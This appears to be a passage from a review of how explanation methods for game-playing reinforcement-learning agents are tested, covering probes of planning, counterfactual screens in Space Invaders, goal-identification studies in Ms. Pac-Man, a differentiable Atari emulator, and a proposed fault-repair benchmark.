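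Bush and colleagues responded by testing alternatives. They trained probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, which should be possible if the plan were a list of moves. These probes had access to a whole layer and 64 times as many parameters, but did only slightly better than probes given only the board. Bush and colleagues say this falsifies the idea that the agent plans with such a list. That claim is slightly too strong, since the agent could store the list in a form that a linear probe can't detect. But the result does show that the method can be used to rule out a plausible hypothesis.

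The researchers who found the path channels inspected all 96 channels by hand and arrived at much the same concepts as the earlier probes. This support is only partly independent, because they already knew about those probes. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

### Other networks and games

Bush and colleagues also examined a ResNet agent, which has no memory. Its plan for the boxes became clearer over roughly the first ten of its 24 blocks of layers, and its plan for its own route kept improving until about the sixteenth. A network can therefore build a plan while computing a single move, so finding a plan does not show that an agent has memory.

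The Sokoban study also reports preliminary evidence of planning by a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, a simplified version of Pac-Man, and outlines how the method might work in Breakout. Researchers could probe an agent for the bricks it will remove over the next ten hits, then edit its internal representation of those bricks to make it dig elsewhere. This would test more directly than a saliency map whether the agent aims to dig a tunnel, because it would change the tunnel the agent expects without changing the wall.

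## Tests whose right answer is known in advance

Some experimenters decide the right answer before they test a method. Greydanus and colleagues did this with their hint pixels, as did de Haan and colleagues when they printed the previous action on the screen. Others have kept an agent from seeing one object, trained agents for different goals, rebuilt the console, or proposed breaking an agent and scoring attempts to repair it. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could check a probe's predictions against the Sokoban agent's later moves, but had no correct account of its plan set in advance.

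### A ship the agent could not see

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. They asked non-experts in machine learning to distinguish it from a normal agent.

Finding a fault that people would not notice for themselves took several attempts. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half. Hiding the bullets made the agent shelter under the barriers for most of the game. Hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were, and no agent learned to play well without seeing the enemies. The agent that couldn't see its ship needed much more training than the normal one but ended up with almost the same score.

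The explanations were counterfactual states, screens altered as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. To make them, Olson and colleagues trained an encoder $E$ that reduces a screen $s$ to 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this, so $E(s)$ should keep only what has no bearing on the action. A generator $G$ learns to redraw the screen from $E(s)$ and the action probabilities $\pi$. To show what would have made the agent move right, they search for probabilities $\pi'$ that favour "move right" but correspond to an internal state close to the agent's real one, and draw

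$$s' = G(E(s), \pi').$$

If the ship has moved in the new picture, that suggests its position matters to the agent. In the pictures for the blinded agent, the ship never moved.

Each participant played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent had a fault and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they studied 20 explained screens, ten per agent, noted what each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their notes and answered both questions again. A comparison group of the same size saw real screens instead of generated ones. The real screens were the closest matches, from 25 million steps of play, on which the agent had acted differently.

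| Explanation (30 people each) | Found the faulty agent from video | Found it after the explanations | Also named the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 18 (60%) |
| Nearest real screens | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) | 5 (17%) |

Before seeing the explanations, none of the 60 participants correctly identified both the agent and its fault, although guessing would produce seven or eight such answers. An agent that plays well presumably appears to track its ship's position. The generated screens corrected this impression for most participants. The real screens often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and some showed the ship in a new place, which hid the fault.

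The test was easier than finding a fault in practice, because participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty and chose its blind spot from a list of four. Olson and colleagues also trained the encoder to remove more information about the action for the blinded agent than for most of their agents, so that its pictures would show visible changes. Some of the contrast between the two sets of pictures may therefore come from this training choice.

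### Pictures that did not change the action

A counterfactual state is a generated screen on which the agent is supposed to act differently, and anyone with the agent can check whether it does. The generator's training doesn't enforce this, because the generator never receives the agent's response to a finished picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, ran this check on the same two Space Invaders agents in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). The pictures produced the intended action only 18 per cent of the time for the normal agent and 17 per cent for the blinded one. The game has six actions, so if the targets were spread evenly, pictures that led to arbitrary actions would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

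Participants could still find the fault because they only needed to notice which object never changed. Huber and colleagues point out that this can identify an object the agent can't see, even if the pictures show incorrectly how the other objects would have to change. A test with a known answer therefore checks only the part of an explanation that the answer covers.

Olson and colleagues had argued against judging counterfactual states by the agent's response, since an agent can respond strongly to a picture that no person would take for a real screen. That is a good reason not to trust a high score, but a low score is still a failure, because the explanation is false if the agent does not take the other action.

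Huber and colleagues instead treat the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They sort screens by the action the agent chose and train a generator to turn screens from one group into screens from another. The result has to look like a real screen, a second network has to assign it to the target action, and translating it back has to recover the original. The generated screens produced the intended action 70 per cent of the time for the normal agent and 53 per cent for the blinded one. They also left the ship unchanged for the blinded agent, which couldn't see it.

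The agents receive four frames, but both methods draw only the newest. Huber and colleagues therefore copied each picture four times and gave the agent the copies as its stack, so every alien and bullet appeared to stand still, which rarely if ever happens in ordinary play. The comparison between the methods is reasonable because both were tested this way, but all these percentages might be different with moving objects.

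The planted fault also concerned the present screen. Olson and colleagues state that they do not focus on the long-term effects of following a policy. The blinded agent might have inferred its position from the shots it had fired, which would mean using earlier observations, but neither study tested this.

### Agents with known goals

Researchers can also fix the right answer by changing an agent's reward, which is more natural than hiding part of its screen. Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first was rewarded with the ordinary game score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most, the second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it took without being killed by a ghost. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point if they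 chose the object that matched the agent's reward and no wrong ones.

The 30 people without explanations averaged 0.8 out of three points, the 28 with Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and the 23 with the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's advantage over both was statistically significant. But neither method helped people decide which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that deciding this also requires knowledge of the game. An agent that hunts blue ghosts can collect very high rewards in a shorter life, though people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer scores more.

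In a 2025 study, Towers and colleagues asked participants to identify an agent's goal. Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, and rated their confidence in every answer. Only one kind of explanation, a video of a similar training situation, helped people identify all four goals.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The next table groups "confident" with "very confident" and "unconfident" with "very unconfident".

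| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| SARFA saliency map | 47% | 24% | 18% |

Without the video, people were right in 29.3 per cent of their confident answers and 27.5 per cent of their unconfident ones, so their confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. They also rated the description of the next action nearly as helpful for understanding the goal as the video (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), though it led to about half as many correct answers, a difference that a study using only ratings would have missed.

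With SARFA, the most common answer for every goal was a wrong one, so the errors were not just random guesses. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect certain objects to matter for a given goal and that the network relies on others. If so, a map that accurately shows what the network relies on could still mislead people about the goal. The study therefore shows that these maps don't help people infer goals, but it doesn't show that the maps are inaccurate.

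The answer key in these tests can be wrong, because the experimenters know which reward they used in training but not what the agent learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues' agent earned rewards only for opening chests, yet it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. In a test like these, a participant who said that this agent was pursuing keys would be marked wrong despite describing it correctly. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their Ms. Pac-Man agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly. Experimenters could make the answer key more reliable by first changing the game to check each agent's goal, for instance by moving the dots and seeing whether the dot-eating agent follows them.

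### A console that gradients can pass through

Even the best-controlled experiment on a trained network reveals only part of its mechanism. Maier and colleagues instead started from a complex machine whose mechanism is fully known. They were following Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor. The patterns Jonas and Kording found looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip is organised. The Atari 2600 contains a cheaper version of the same chip.

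Many explanation methods need gradients, which an ordinary emulator doesn't provide because its operations on whole numbers and yes-or-no conditions change in jumps. Maier and colleagues therefore wrote two emulators, in Julia and Python, each with a hard mode and a soft mode. The hard mode works like any exact emulator. The soft mode produces the same game and also supplies gradients.

It does this partly by rewriting operations as arithmetic. Suppose the memory holds the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4, and the program reads the third. The soft mode calculates

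$$0\times 7 + 0\times 2 + 1\times 9 + 0\times 4 = 9.$$

The result is the same as that of an ordinary read, but the weights also form a gradient, which shows that the value came only from the third cell.

Decisions need an approximation. Suppose the program jumps ahead by 10 places if a certain bit is set. The soft mode replaces the yes-or-no condition with a smooth curve, which for a set bit might give 0.9975 instead of 1, or a jump of 9.975 places. No program could run on such jumps, so the emulator combines the two values:

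$$\text{soft} + \text{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft}) = 9.975 + \text{sg}(0.025) = 10.$$

The function sg ("stop gradient") returns its input unchanged, but the computer treats the result as a constant when calculating gradients. The game uses the exact value of 10, and the gradient comes from the smooth curve. Maier and colleagues call it a surrogate gradient because it is the gradient of the approximation, not of the real jump.

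Both emulators were compared with XITARI, the emulator that DeepMind released with its deep Q-network. After a standard start and a fixed series of actions, the console's memory and every pixel on the screen matched in every frame of all 64 games. The comparison also exposed a fault in XITARI, which used the time of day to fill part of the cartridge's memory. As a result, the screen in one game's demonstration mode differed from run to run even with a fixed random seed. Checks of the console's memory did not reveal the difference. Researchers should therefore run the same game twice without changing anything before they attribute a divergence between two runs to their intervention.

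The main demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon left and right. Maier and colleagues calculated the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick. It was zero everywhere, wrongly implying that the joystick has no effect on the picture. This happens because the console stores the cannon's column as a whole number, which changes with a full push but not with a very small change to the joystick signal.

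Treating the cannon's column as a continuous position repaired the gradient. A cannon at 40.25 is drawn three quarters in column 40 and one quarter in column 41, so a small shift changes the picture slightly. The gradient for "right" then fell entirely on the cannon. In a test of which joystick direction would move the cannon to the right, the gradient was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

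This is clear evidence that a gradient can be wrong about a cause that everyone can verify. It is weaker evidence for the repair, because Maier and colleagues knew where the gradient should appear and added the component that put it there. Their demonstration covers one control path and does not compare explanation methods.

Maier and colleagues also did not study a learned agent, and they leave that extension to later work. They state that their gradients explain the known machine, not a policy. A gradient from an agent's action back to the pixels it has just received doesn't pass through the console, so the joystick result doesn't discredit ordinary gradient maps. The console matters when an explanation traces an effect through the game, as in "it can hit the ball now because it moved up half a second ago". The earlier move affects the present one through the paddle's position, and a naive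 gradient through that position could vanish as it did for the cannon.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Delfosse and colleagues saw from a decision tree that their Pong agent was following the opponent's paddle. They removed that paddle from the agent's input and got an agent that could play without it. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, based on this kind of success. The experimenters put a known fault into an agent's training code or environment. A coding agent based on a large language model then tries to repair the fault using one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly to test its guesses.

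The score depends only on how well the repaired agent performs. If $P$ stands for performance on the task,

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, where "clean" refers to an agent that never had the fault. If the broken agent earns 2 points, the clean one 10 and the repaired one 8, the score is $6/8 = 0.75$.

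A good coding agent might fix many faults without any explanation, so the design has two controls. In the first, the agent has the code and the environment but no explanation method. If it scores 0.5 there, the method in the example gets credit for only 0.25. In the second, which Rachum and colleagues call the cheat oracle, the agent receives a plain description of the fault. The oracle's score gives a rough upper limit and shows how much of the difficulty is in repairing a fault after it has been diagnosed.

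Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will do worse than no method on some fault, because it will draw attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They cite the rise in accuracy from 57 to 90 per cent in Olson and colleagues' study, and these figures match the original. In the same study, accuracy fell from 63 to 47 per cent in the group that saw the nearest real screens. That result is closer to the prediction, although with 30 people the fall was not statistically significant.

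### A short-sighted agent

One of the proposed faults is training the agent with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes it give much less weight to later rewards. In Treasure Grid, the agent moves around a board of 6 by 6 squares with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1 and pits that take away 5. A reward ten steps away, the distance between opposite corners if the agent can't move diagonally, keeps about 90 per cent of its value with the normal discount factor but only about 0.0006 per cent ($0.3^{10}$) with the faulty one.

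| Discount factor | Small treasure, one step away | Large treasure, ten steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00006 |

The healthy agent should cross the board, and the faulty one should take the small treasure. Rachum and colleagues call this fault "mild myopia", though an agent with it would take the large treasure only if it were at most one step further away than the small one.

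The correct explanation here is that the agent ignores the large treasure because the expected reward comes too late. But another proposed fault produces similar behaviour. If training caps every reward at 1, large and small treasures are worth the same to the agent, and it again takes the nearest. If the explanation is only that the agent prefers small treasures nearby, it fits both faults.

A state intervention can distinguish the short-sighted agent from the one with capped rewards. The experimenter puts a small treasure one step away and a large one two steps away, and lets the agent take only one. For the short-sighted agent, the large treasure is worth $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$ and the small one 0.3, so it should take the large one. For the agent with capped rewards, the large treasure is worth about 0.98 and the small one 0.99, so it should take the small one. A good explanation method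 should lead the coding agent to an experiment like this.

The coding agent may not need an explanation, however. It can read the training code, and a discount factor of 0.3 is unusual enough to attract attention. If the coding agent already repairs the RL agent in the control without explanations, no method can get much credit, however accurately it explains the RL agent's short-sightedness. The benchmark would test explanations of this fault better if the coding agent could run and retrain the RL agent but not see the discount factor.

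The planned benchmark also differs from tests of agents that play games from the screen. Besides Treasure Grid, the candidate environments are simulations of data-centre cooling and traffic lights, and possibly the pole-balancing task CartPole. None is an Atari game. Rachum and colleagues note that a language model reads structured text differently from how a person reads a picture, so a heat map that helps one might not help the other. Their paper presents a design and hypotheses but no results. It leaves the pilot run to a follow-up, which does not appear to have been published by early October 2026.
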